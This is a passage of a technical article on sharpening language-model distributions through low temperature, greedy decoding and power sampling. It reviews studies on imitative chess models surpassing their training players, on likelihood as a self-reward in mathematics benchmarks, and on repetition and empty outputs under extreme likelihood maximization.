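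One test used the likelihoods of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pick the better of two responses in the RM-Bench benchmark. The choices were right 70.2 percent of the time on average, against 70.1 percent for the best of four purpose-built reward models. Accuracy was 85 percent on chat but only 57 percent on mathematics and 53 percent on code, where the purpose-built models also did poorly. The result is weaker evidence about pure imitators, because developers had already trained this model further to follow instructions.

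Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar result for fine-tuning on example responses. They point out that total likelihood favours short texts, since each extra token can only lower it. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) corrects for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. Li, Vu and colleagues instead subtract the log-probability that a half-trained copy of the model assigns to the same token. In an arithmetic problem about overtime pay, the resulting score was low for the one wrong number in an otherwise fluent answer. The subtraction cancels out text to which both copies assign the same probability, such as a stock phrase that the half-trained copy has already learned. The score is therefore closer to a measure of skill, but it is no longer the likelihood that low temperature sharpens.

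Wording is a problem for likelihood more generally. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same preferences between responses. The first kind scored a response by how much training had changed its log-probability, and the second used a separate output for the score. The first kind relied more on exact wording and usually ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately, but it did as well or better on new subjects. A response's probability therefore reflects its wording as well as its quality.

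### When people act from habit

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study people who choose under time pressure. Their formula includes habit and can be written as h(a) × exp(beta × u(a)), where h(a) is how often someone would choose a with no time to think. As people get more time, beta rises and h stays the same, so they eventually choose the best option. Sharpening instead raises the whole product, including h, to the power alpha.

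Suppose taxi drivers can take a familiar road or a new bypass. From habit alone, they would take the familiar road four times as often as the bypass. The bypass is better, which doubles its odds, so the drivers' weights are 4 for the familiar road and 2 for the bypass.

| | Familiar road | Bypass (better) |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers as they are | 67% | 33% |
| Beta doubled, same habit | 50% | 50% |
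| Beta multiplied by 4, same habit | 20% | 80% |
| Sharpened, alpha = 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Sharpened, alpha = 4 | 94% | 6% |

The drivers would move to the bypass if they thought more, but more sharpening keeps them on the old road. Greedy decoding picks the better of two options only if its advantage in beta × u exceeds the logarithm of the habit ratio. Here the advantage is log 2 and the habit ratio is 4, so greedy decoding picks the old road.

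The term h can also stand for how easily an action comes to mind, or how many people can do it. A brilliant solution may be rare because few people think of it, even though nearly everyone would prefer it once they saw it. Sharpening treats such a solution the same way as an action that is rare because people reject it.

Human habits do appear in imitative models. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared the moves of Maia, a neural network trained to predict human chess moves, with those of Leela, a strong engine, to look for documented human biases. Most of the biases seemed to be present in Maia's moves. For example, Maia chose fewer moves on the sides of the board than Leela did, although it retreated no less often.

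### When people differ

An imitative model usually learns from many people, and its probability for an action is an average over all of them. Each person's choices also vary. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that the same amateur chess player won't always choose the same move in the same position. Sharpening helps if the demonstrators' good choices match one another more often than their bad ones do.

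Suppose 30 percent of players find the best move in a chess position. In one version, the other 70 percent split among 14 different mistakes, at 5 percent each. In another, 40 percent make the same tempting mistake, and the remaining 30 percent split among six others.

| | Best move, mistakes scattered | Best move, one mistake shared | The shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 30% | 30% | 40% |
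| Alpha = 2 | 72% | 34% | 60% |
| Alpha = 4 | 99% | 24% | 76% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Sharpening favours the best move even when most players get the position wrong, provided their mistakes are scattered enough that each is less common than the best move. If many players share one mistake and it is more common than the best move, strong sharpening favours that mistake. Mild sharpening still makes the best move slightly more likely, because it takes probability from the six rare mistakes, but under stronger sharpening only the popular mistake gains.

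Differences in goals work the same way, and the most likely action may serve only a minority's goal. Suppose that 40 percent of a company's managers want to sell it, while 60 percent want to save it but divide equally between three rescue plans. Each plan then has a probability of 20 percent. Greedy decoding selects the sale because more managers favour it than any single plan, whatever their reasons.

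### Outplaying the players in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether an imitator can achieve transcendence, which they define as earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data. In their setting, each expert is equally likely to have produced any example, so a perfect imitator's average reward under plain sampling is the mean of the experts' averages, which cannot exceed the best expert's. Sampling at a low enough temperature achieves transcendence if and only if always choosing the most likely action earns a higher average reward than the best expert does. They prove that this condition holds for a single expert who plays perfectly except for occasional random moves, and for a group in which each expert is perfect on some positions and random on the rest.

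Zhang and colleagues drew on about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game one character at a time. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models were given no board, rules or player ratings, and were not rewarded for winning. Each model played 300 games against three levels of the engine Stockfish, whose ratings Zhang and colleagues had calibrated on Lichess. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

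At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. They surpassed the best players in their training data only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not do so at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000-capped model had played at the lowest temperature and, for comparison, drew 100 moves at T = 1 in each position where it had moved. According to Stockfish, the model's average chance of winning was 37.8 percent with the moves drawn at T = 1 and 40.0 percent with the moves it had played at the lowest temperature. In some positions the gain was above 5 points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and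 blunder in different ways.

To explain why the 1500-capped model failed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who does. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times and found, as their explanation predicts, the most variety in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500. This is only suggestive, since there were just three datasets and most middlegame positions are too rare to include. The models' ratings also come from games against an engine, while the players earned theirs against other people.

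Maia-1100, a version of Maia trained on games by players rated between 1100 and 1200, shows a similar gap. *ChessArena* (2025) gives it a rating of about 1600 on sites where people play. The paper also describes Maia-1100 as partly based on tree search, so choosing likely moves may not explain the whole difference.

Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors is not evidence of novel solutions or abstract reasoning. Sharpening can favour a good move only if it is already popular.

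### Three ways to surpass the demonstrators

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two others. They tested all three with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places. In the denoising test, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on paragraphs from 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts. The model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at T = 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

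As Abreu and colleagues note, real non-experts often share misconceptions, and a majority vote then fails. A model can still do well through skill selection if people write mostly about what they know. When the simulated experts did this and there were enough of them, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. In principle, skill selection doesn't depend on low temperature. If lawyers write all the text about law and cryptographers write all the text about codes, an exact imitator is better across both subjects than any one contributor.

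Skill generalization means combining facts that no single expert knew all of. A larger model correctly answered 34 percent of questions that required this, compared with 20 percent for a simple baseline. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 percent correctly. Here the gain comes from what the model learned, which sharpening can use only if the right combination is already likely.

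### The likeliest move and the best move

If likelihood measured only how well a move serves the aim of winning, an imitator's likeliest move would usually be the one chosen by a program that searches for winning moves. Studies of human move prediction give some idea of how often the two agree. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) compares the likeliest move of Maia-2, a later version of Maia fine-tuned for the study, with the move preferred by a tree search built on the same network. On average, the search's move matched the human's 18.7 percent less often than the likeliest move did. The search ran only 100 simulated continuations per move, so the drop may partly reflect how it explored.

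*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares several predictors of human moves on about 884,000 positions from Lichess. Search hardly changed the accuracy of one model, Allie, which matched the human move 55.7 percent of the time without search and 55.9 percent with it. The paper's own model, Maia-3, reached 57.1 percent without search. Search may be more useful for predicting experts, whose moves are more likely to be close to the best. *Matilda* (2026) adds engine search to Maia-3's predictions for players rated above 2500.

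The difference is clearer in playing strength. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 210-million-parameter model on 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. The model always plays the legal move to which it assigns the highest probability, and it was rated 1837 in games against a weakened Stockfish. That scale differs from Lichess's, so we can't use the figure to judge whether the model outplays the people whose games it learned from. But Badanin also cites a 270-million-parameter transformer that learned Stockfish's estimates of how good each move is and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895. Neither model uses search. The large gap is probably due mainly to their training data, since the second model learned from a direct measure of winning chances and the first only from people's moves.

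### Whose goal it is

Low temperature can therefore advance the demonstrators' goals, sometimes further than the demonstrators do. A sharpened imitator sometimes behaves as if it had a goal. But the log-probability it maximizes reflects people's habits, abilities and common mistakes as well as their goals, and sharpening strengthens the influence of all of these together.

The implied goal may also differ from the one a developer has in mind. In the earlier office example, people do ordinary work 70 percent of the time and excellent work 9 percent. If these frequencies reflect noisy but sensible choices, the workers prefer ordinary work, perhaps because excellent work is tiring. The employer's utility function ranks excellent work higher, but sharpening makes ordinary work even more likely.

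Choosing the likeliest action has an advantage when the employer's utility function leaves something out. Fraud is rare in the office, perhaps because the workers think it wrong or fear getting caught, and a sharpened imitator keeps this reluctance even if nobody has written it down. But it also keeps the workers' indifference, so if they don't care about some harm to outsiders, that harm doesn't make an action less likely.

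If the noisy-choice model is literally true, greedy decoding always picks the action with the highest utility for the demonstrators. But that action is also the one people take most often, so it is much less extreme than the fraud that would maximize the employer's score.

The implied goal can be changed only by changing the base distribution, for instance with a new prompt, whereas an external utility function can be changed separately. Badanin fine-tuned the chess model to follow written descriptions of a playing style. A prompt describing queenside castling and a pawn attack on the enemy king raised the share of games in which the model castled queenside from 13 to 94 percent. The model still chose its likeliest move, but the prompt had changed which moves were likely.

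## How much ability does sharpening add without a reward?

Sharpening alone can make a small language model much better at mathematics and programming. In the best-known experiment, it raised a model's score on a set of competition problems from 49.6 to 74.8 percent, close to the 78.5 percent from training with a reward. Ordinary low-temperature sampling produces most of that gain, and the rest is smaller or absent on harder problems. Sharpening helps only where the model tends to give correct answers a higher probability than incorrect ones.

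### Why likely answers can be better than typical ones

Choosing among a model's outputs by the model's own probabilities cannot add information that the model lacks. Huang and colleagues (2024), who treat log-likelihood as a "self-reward", argue that the gain comes from computation. A model may contain "hidden knowledge" that plain sampling rarely brings out. They use the term "sharpening mechanism" when the outputs with the highest self-reward also do best at the task.

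Suppose only one text answers a question correctly, and a model assigns it a probability of 0.02. The remaining probability is spread evenly over 9,800 wrong texts, at 0.0001 each. A single draw is right 2 percent of the time, but the correct text is 200 times as likely as any other. Drawing 50 texts and keeping the likeliest gives the correct text 64 percent of the time, and drawing 200 gives it 98 percent of the time. Sampling from the power distribution with alpha = 2 gives it 80 percent of the time.

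Scoring a text is much easier than finding the most likely one, so the most likely text can remain unknown. Scoring takes one pass through the text, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most likely text means searching all possible texts, and Huang and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard in the worst case. A method that always did it quickly would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known quick method.

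Greedy decoding always finds the mode if the mode's probability is above one half. The probability of each token in a text, given the tokens before it, is at least the probability of the whole text. Each token of the mode therefore also has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks it. If the mode's probability is one half or less, greedy decoding can miss it.

### What the base distribution has to be like

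The theory's main requirement is coverage, meaning that the mode must turn up often enough for sampling to find it. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the mode's probability, which is 50 in the example. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that draws and scores texts needs a number of draws proportional to this figure. The figure could be extremely large for a long text, but they also prove versions of their results that require only a nearly maximal likelihood, and these need much less coverage.

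Reward training with log-likelihood as the reward also needs a margin between the mode and the runner-up. If their probabilities are 0.100 and 0.099, their rewards differ by only 0.01, and alpha must be about 219 to make the mode nine times as likely as the runner-up. Keeping the most likely of N draws doesn't need this margin, because it picks the mode over the runner-up whenever both are drawn.

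Neither condition mentions correctness. The theory describes when a model can reach its own likeliest output, and assumes that this output is worth having. We can state what that assumption requires for a single question. Let A be the share of correct answers under the power distribution with exponent alpha. A slight increase in alpha changes the logarithm of each text's probability in proportion to its log-likelihood minus the average log-likelihood, so A changes at the rate

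A(1 − A) × (average log-likelihood of correct answers − average log-likelihood of incorrect answers),

with both averages taken over texts drawn at the current alpha. More sharpening helps on that question exactly as long as the correct answers are likelier on average. The averages shift as alpha grows, so a gain can later become a loss. If the model never answers correctly, A is zero and stays there.

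### Keeping the likeliest of 50 answers

Huang and colleagues tested the assumption on seven general models, using questions in mathematics, logic and science. For each question, they drew 50 answers at T = 1 and kept the one with the highest total likelihood. The most likely answer beat a single draw for every combination of model and task. For every model, it also beat greedy decoding on at least one task, but not always on all of them. Most of the benefit usually came within the first 10 or 20 draws.

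They also found that correct answers had higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones in every combination they examined. The comparison pools all the questions in a task, which weakens it as evidence for sharpening. If models answer easy questions both more confidently and more accurately, that alone could produce the pattern. Sharpening helps only if the difference holds among answers to the same question, and the gains over plain draws are better evidence of that.

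Drawing more samples sometimes made the results worse. One cause was that the likelihoods of weak models, such as Llama3.2-3B-Instruct on some tasks, carried little information about correctness. Another was that total likelihood favours short answers. GPT-3.5 lost accuracy on school mathematics because its short answers left out the working. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens generally gave larger gains.

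Fine-tuning can build this kind of selection into the model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini on its own most likely answers and then sampled from it at T = 1. Its accuracy exceeded that of the original model under greedy decoding by 19 percent on competition mathematics, 12 percent on logic puzzles and 2 percent on school mathematics, all in relative terms. They report the best checkpoint from each training run, which probably inflates these figures.

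All seven general models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiments do not show how sharpening affects a model trained only to imitate human text.

### Power sampling step by step

Karan and Du aimed at the power distribution itself, mostly with models that had not had instruction training. Their power sampling uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a general method for sampling from a distribution when only the ratios between probabilities are known. The sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute, cancels out of every ratio. With alpha = 4, the procedure is as follows:

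1. Write a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, keep everything before it, and write a new ending from there at the same temperature.
3. Divide the new version's likelihood, raised to the power alpha, by the old version's. Multiply the result by the probability of proposing the old version from the new one, divided by the probability of proposing the new version from the old one.
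4. If the result is 1 or more, accept the new version. If it is less than 1, accept the new version with that probability, and otherwise keep the old one.
5. After ten such attempts, add another block and repeat, up to 3,072 tokens.

Low-temperature proposals already favour some texts, so without the correction in step 3 these texts would come up too often. Occasionally accepting a less likely version lets the sampler leave a text that is more likely only than its close neighbours.

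The two-token language from earlier shows why this works. The base distribution gives *ab* a probability of 0.44 and *ba* and *bb* 0.28 each, and alpha is 2. In this simplified version, every proposal is a completely new text drawn from the base distribution, so the ratio in step 3 reduces to the new text's probability divided by the old one's. A sampler holding *ba* or *bb* moves to *ab* 44 percent of the time, since it always accepts that proposal. A sampler holding *ab* receives *ba* or *bb* as a proposal 56 percent of the time and accepts it with probability 0.28/0.44, so it leaves *ab* about 36 percent of the time. The moves in and out balance when the sampler holds *ab* 55 percent of the time, which is its share under the power distribution.

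In the real procedure, the proposal temperature is 1/alpha, and the ratio simplifies differently. The probabilities of the chosen tokens cancel, leaving a product with one factor for each rewritten token. Each factor is the sum of all next-token probabilities at that position, each raised to the power alpha. This sum is close to 1 when one token has nearly all the probability and small when the probability is spread over many tokens. The sampler therefore tends to keep endings along which the next-token probabilities were more concentrated.

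### The gains over low temperature and reward training

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO, a standard form of reward training, which here rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, were:

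| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training (GRPO) | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, low temperature alone gave two thirds of the improvement from reward training, and power sampling gave 87 percent. On programming, power sampling did better than the reward-trained model, whose reward training covered only mathematics. The difference was largest for Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which scored 21.3 percent on HumanEval under plain sampling, 73.2 percent with power sampling and 13.4 percent after reward training. Reward training barely improved this model even on MATH500, so it was a weak baseline.

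Power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. This multiple is the number of attempts per block (10) times the answer length (679 tokens), divided by four times the block size (192 tokens). It grows with answer length, reaching 40 for an answer of 3,072 tokens.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, cut the time per question by a factor of up to about ten. Their method considers eight candidates for what comes next, writes eight trial continuations of each, and favours candidates whose continuations are likely, without rewriting drafts. On Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in any of these studies of power sampling, it scored 74.8 percent on MATH500, against 57.7 percent for plain sampling and 68.2 percent for low temperature.

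A later replication in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, with eight runs of the original sampler per test, found smaller gains over low temperature. With Qwen2.5-7B, the sampler beat low temperature on HumanEval by 2.5 points, compared with the 9.8 points Karan and Du had found. On GPQA Diamond, plain sampling, low temperature and the original sampler scored within 0.1 points of one another.

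The same paper improves the sampler by changing where it starts rewriting. A random position usually falls in the middle of routine working, where a new ending changes little. The modified sampler is more likely to start where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, which often marks a choice of approach. In a test on MATH500, 63 percent of the answers obtained by rewriting from such positions were distinct, compared with 47 percent from positions with very small jumps. The change raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score from 73.1 to 79.0 percent.

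### Whether the samplers reach the power distribution

In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that these samplers succeed by finding likely texts, and that none of them comes close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of compute. In the original procedure, the log-likelihoods of competing endings differ by tens of units, so the sampler nearly always takes the more likely ending and soon gets stuck on one text. In the method of Ji and colleagues, the average over trial continuations depends almost entirely on the most likely one.

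The third sampler they examined, Power-SMC, extends many partial texts in parallel and periodically replaces the less promising ones with copies of the more promising ones. In a run with 64 partial texts, nearly all the weight fell on about eight of them within 64 tokens, and the final texts descended from only six distinct beginnings. The likelihoods of its outputs hardly changed when alpha rose from 1.5 to 4, although the power distribution changes a great deal over that range.

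If finding likely texts is what matters, a simpler search should do nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tested several on MATH500:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoding | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Likeliest of N, total likelihood | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Likeliest of N, average per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
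| Likeliest of N, pruned every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Training toward the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The pruned version generates 16 texts at once. Every 64 tokens, it keeps the four most likely and copies them to return to 16. For Qwen2.5-7B, it recovers 6.9 of the 7.5 points by which Power-SMC beats low temperature. Ranking by average likelihood recovers 4.1 points, and ranking by total likelihood recovers none. The critique is therefore right that a crude search can match a sophisticated sampler, but the result depends heavily on how likelihood is measured.

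*Cutting at Decision Points* partly answers the critique. Its modified sampler beat choosing the most likely of N samples, ranked by average likelihood, in 11 of 12 comparisons where the simpler method could generate at least as many tokens. Careful rewriting is therefore more than an inefficient way to draw extra samples. The comparisons did not include pruning, the simple method that came closest in the other study.

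### What happens when a model does reach it

Talwar and colleagues also trained models directly toward the power distribution, using log-likelihood as the reward. They started from low-temperature sampling, so the training only had to correct for what each token leads to, and they raised alpha in stages from 1.5 to 4. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best score of any method on MATH500 and raised GPQA Diamond from 35.9 to 41.0 percent, though GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so that gain could partly be chance. On Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, the same training did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500 and made almost no difference on GPQA Diamond.

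Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training, collapsed into very short outputs. This is unsurprising given how the power distribution works. Suppose a model writes a full solution 99.9 percent of the time and one particular short reply the other 0.1 percent. If each full solution has 300 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its probability is about 2 × 10^−14, so there are tens of trillions of full solutions. At alpha = 4, the short reply becomes about 10^29 times as likely as all of them together.

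The approximate samplers avoided this collapse because they never got close enough to the power distribution. Sampling closer to that distribution can therefore produce worse answers. Instruction-tuned models may avoid the collapse because their training sets the length of a reply more firmly.

The original sampler also has a length bias. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sampler's code rewrites an ending only up to the current end of the text. A rewrite can end the text early, and later rewrites can't lengthen it again. Over many rewrites this would favour short texts, but Karan and Du's answers on MATH500 were slightly longer than those from plain sampling, so the bias seems to have been mild there.

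### Likely texts and likely answers

People usually care about a solution's final answer, and many solutions can lead to the same answer. Sharpening whole texts does not account for this. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) shows that sharpening can make a correct draw more likely while boosting the strongest wrong answer even more.

Suppose three solutions, each with a probability of 0.12, lead to the correct answer. One wrong solution has a probability of 0.20, and the remaining 0.44 is spread over 44 wrong solutions with different answers.

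| | Correct answer | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Alpha = 2 | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Alpha = 2.5 | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Alpha = 4 | 28% | 72% | under 1% |

At alpha = 2.5, a single draw is more likely to be correct than before, but a majority vote over many draws picks the wrong answer. At alpha = 4, a single draw is less likely to be correct than before, as happened when many chess players shared the same mistake.

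In Yang and colleagues' experiments, replacing ordinary samples with samples from the power distribution at alpha = 4 made majority votes less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. They also note that the same alpha changes the sampling distribution far more for some questions than for others. When alpha is only slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the base distribution is about ½(alpha − 1)² times the variance of the log-likelihood, which differs greatly between questions.

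Voting over ordinary samples also selects by likelihood. It estimates each answer's total probability across all the texts that lead to it, then picks the most probable answer. It needs no reward, but somebody has to decide which texts give the same answer. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a vote over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9 percent on MATH500, above both their power sampler (75.8) and the reward-trained model (78.5). Power sampling did better than voting on most of their other tests of models without reward training.

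### Harder problems and stronger models

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a much wider gap between sharpening and reward training in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. On MATH500, power sampling added 2.35 to 3.5 points across three models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised the score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reward training reached 84.4 percent.

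On problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.0 percent without power sampling, 9.6 percent with it, and 23.1 percent after reward training. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised the model's score from 9.6 to 13.8 percent, but greedy decoding gave nearly the same score. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base did slightly worse with power sampling on both sets of problems.

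Long answers seem to be part of the difficulty. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent. Reward training had doubled the average length of the smaller model's responses, which may have helped it check and correct its work, whereas likelihood does not favour longer responses.

Sharpening also made Qwen3-4B-Base more reliable without extending the range of problems it could solve. In eight attempts at each of the 500 problems in MATH500, the model solved 400 at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Only two problems were solved with power sampling alone, and ten with ordinary sampling alone. Mild sharpening may extend the range, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved more problems within a large number of attempts after Talwar and colleagues trained it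 toward alpha = 1.5.

Basic power sampling adds less to stronger models. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MATH500 from 83.9 to 82.2 percent, though it raised the score on a recent programming benchmark from 48.1 to 53.5 percent. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, it scored lower than ordinary decoding on most benchmarks. Both models had almost certainly had reward training, since they already score far above their base models on AIME.

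Theodoropoulos and colleagues restored the gains with a better search, which runs several samplers at once, each with a different alpha. Samplers with a low alpha try a wider range of solutions, and neighbouring samplers can swap texts, so a likely solution found by one can pass to another with a higher alpha. With four samplers, Qwen3-8B reached 88.0 percent on MATH500. A single sampler given the same number of tokens reached 85.6 percent, so the exchange accounts for part of the improvement. On AIME problems, the score rose from 72.7 percent under ordinary decoding to 78.3 percent.

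All the models in these studies of power sampling have about 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the experiments do not show how much sharpening would add to the much stronger systems now in use.

### Where likelihood stands in for correctness

Power sampling often increases the number of correct answers, although it never checks them. Selecting by likelihood alone can therefore improve outcomes, provided that the more likely answers to a given question are also more often correct. Mathematics and programming suit this method well when wrong answers vary widely and correct solutions resemble one another.

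Sharpening improves general helpfulness less reliably. Karan and Du used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday requests on which another model compares each response with a fixed alternative. Low temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.05 to 5.29, while power sampling raised it to 8.59. Low temperature raised the mathematics model's score from 1.61 to 2.09. A request for a film review has many good replies, and the most typical wording may not be among the best.

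The people who run the method also bring knowledge of outcomes to it. Karan and Du chose alpha = 4 because it gave the best results on reasoning tasks, and used a higher proposal temperature for AlpacaEval because that improved the score. Someone who sharpens a model's answers to mathematics problems after seeing such tests has evidence that likely answers tend to be right, so they are using likelihood as a proxy for an outcome.

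Ji and colleagues warn that their method could amplify a model's hazardous knowledge or biases as well as its mathematical ability, and they recommend using it only on models that have had safety filtering or instruction training. The warning applies most clearly to harmful texts that are already likely compared with the alternatives.

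## What goes wrong when the likeliest output is pursued hard?

Likelihood can be over-optimized like any other score, but the result is usually useless text rather than a harmful scheme. The output tends to be repetitive, empty or endless. Maximizing a profit score can favour fraud, because fraud can be very profitable, whereas maximizing likelihood favours whatever is easiest to predict. More worryingly, sharpening can also remove the ways people limit themselves, such as stopping, resting and asking for help.

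### Why the likeliest sequence is untypical

*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem using a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If we flip it 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, because every tail makes a sequence less likely. That sequence is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 10^28 such sequences, and only one with all heads. The chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads is therefore about 97 percent, while the chance of getting all heads is about 7 × 10^−23.

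Information theory makes this precise with the typical set. The information content of a sequence is its negative log-probability, measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The average for this coin, its entropy H, is 0.97 bits per flip. For N flips and a small tolerance ε, the typical set contains every sequence x with

2^(−N(H + ε)) ≤ p(x) ≤ 2^(−N(H − ε)).

By the law of large numbers, the information per flip converges to H as N grows, so for large enough N the typical set has at least 1 − ε of the probability. With 100 flips and ε = 0.1, the typical set consists of the sequences with 23 to 57 tails, which together have more than 99.9 percent of the probability. The all-heads sequence is outside the set because it has only 0.74 bits per flip.

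Milder sharpening also produces sequences outside the typical set if they are long enough. At T = 0.5, the coin lands heads 69 percent of the time, or about 692 times in 1,000 flips. The original coin would land heads at least that often in only about one in a billion such runs. Likewise, a long text can be unlike anything people write even if people would often choose each of its words.

The theorem does not apply directly to language because its usual form assumes a process with stable long-run statistics. Meister and colleagues point out that language models don't meet this assumption, partly because their texts end. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends the theorem to language models and argues that the texts they can produce are a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts.

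People may also avoid the most predictable wording on purpose, because a sentence in which every word is expected tells the listener little. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is why human text is not the most probable text, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers avoid stating the obvious.

### Repetition and empty translations

In the paper that introduced top-p sampling, Holtzman and colleagues also measured how often different methods produce repetitive text. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 short openings for up to 200 tokens, and counted the passages that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. They also measured perplexity. A perplexity of 12 means a text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 12 equally likely tokens.

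| Method | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |

Each time a phrase is repeated, the model becomes more likely to repeat it again. When Holtzman and colleagues repeated the phrase "I don't know", the model gave it a higher probability each time, and the same happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried. After a few repetitions, the likeliest continuation is to repeat the phrase again.

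Beam search looks less repetitive in the table partly because wider beams tend to produce shorter texts. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the opening.

Stopping immediately was common in translation too. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most likely German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. For more than half the sentences, it was empty. Their search could abandon any partial translation that was already less likely than the best complete one, because each added token lowers a translation's probability. BLEU, in the table, measures overlap with a human translation.

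| Search method | Missed the likeliest translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

An empty translation can be the most likely output even when its probability is low. If a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, its total probability is about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 is more likely, although plain sampling would produce it only once in a thousand tries. The total probability of a good translation falls as sentences get longer, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the most likely translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

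With a stronger translation model, the empty translation was the likeliest output for fewer sentences, 25.8 percent. Ruling out very short translations helped only a little, because many of the likeliest remaining translations were close to the minimum length. Dividing the log-probability by the length fixed the length problem, but exact search still scored slightly lower than ordinary beam search on the subset of sentences tested, with 36.4 BLEU against 37.0.

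Repetition comes from token-by-token sharpening, and empty output comes from whole-text sharpening. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the first converges on the greedy output and the second on the single most likely text. Greedy decoding easily falls into loops because it never looks past the next token. The most likely whole text is often very short, which is also why a model collapsed into short outputs when its training brought it close to the power distribution.

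### Better at first, then worse

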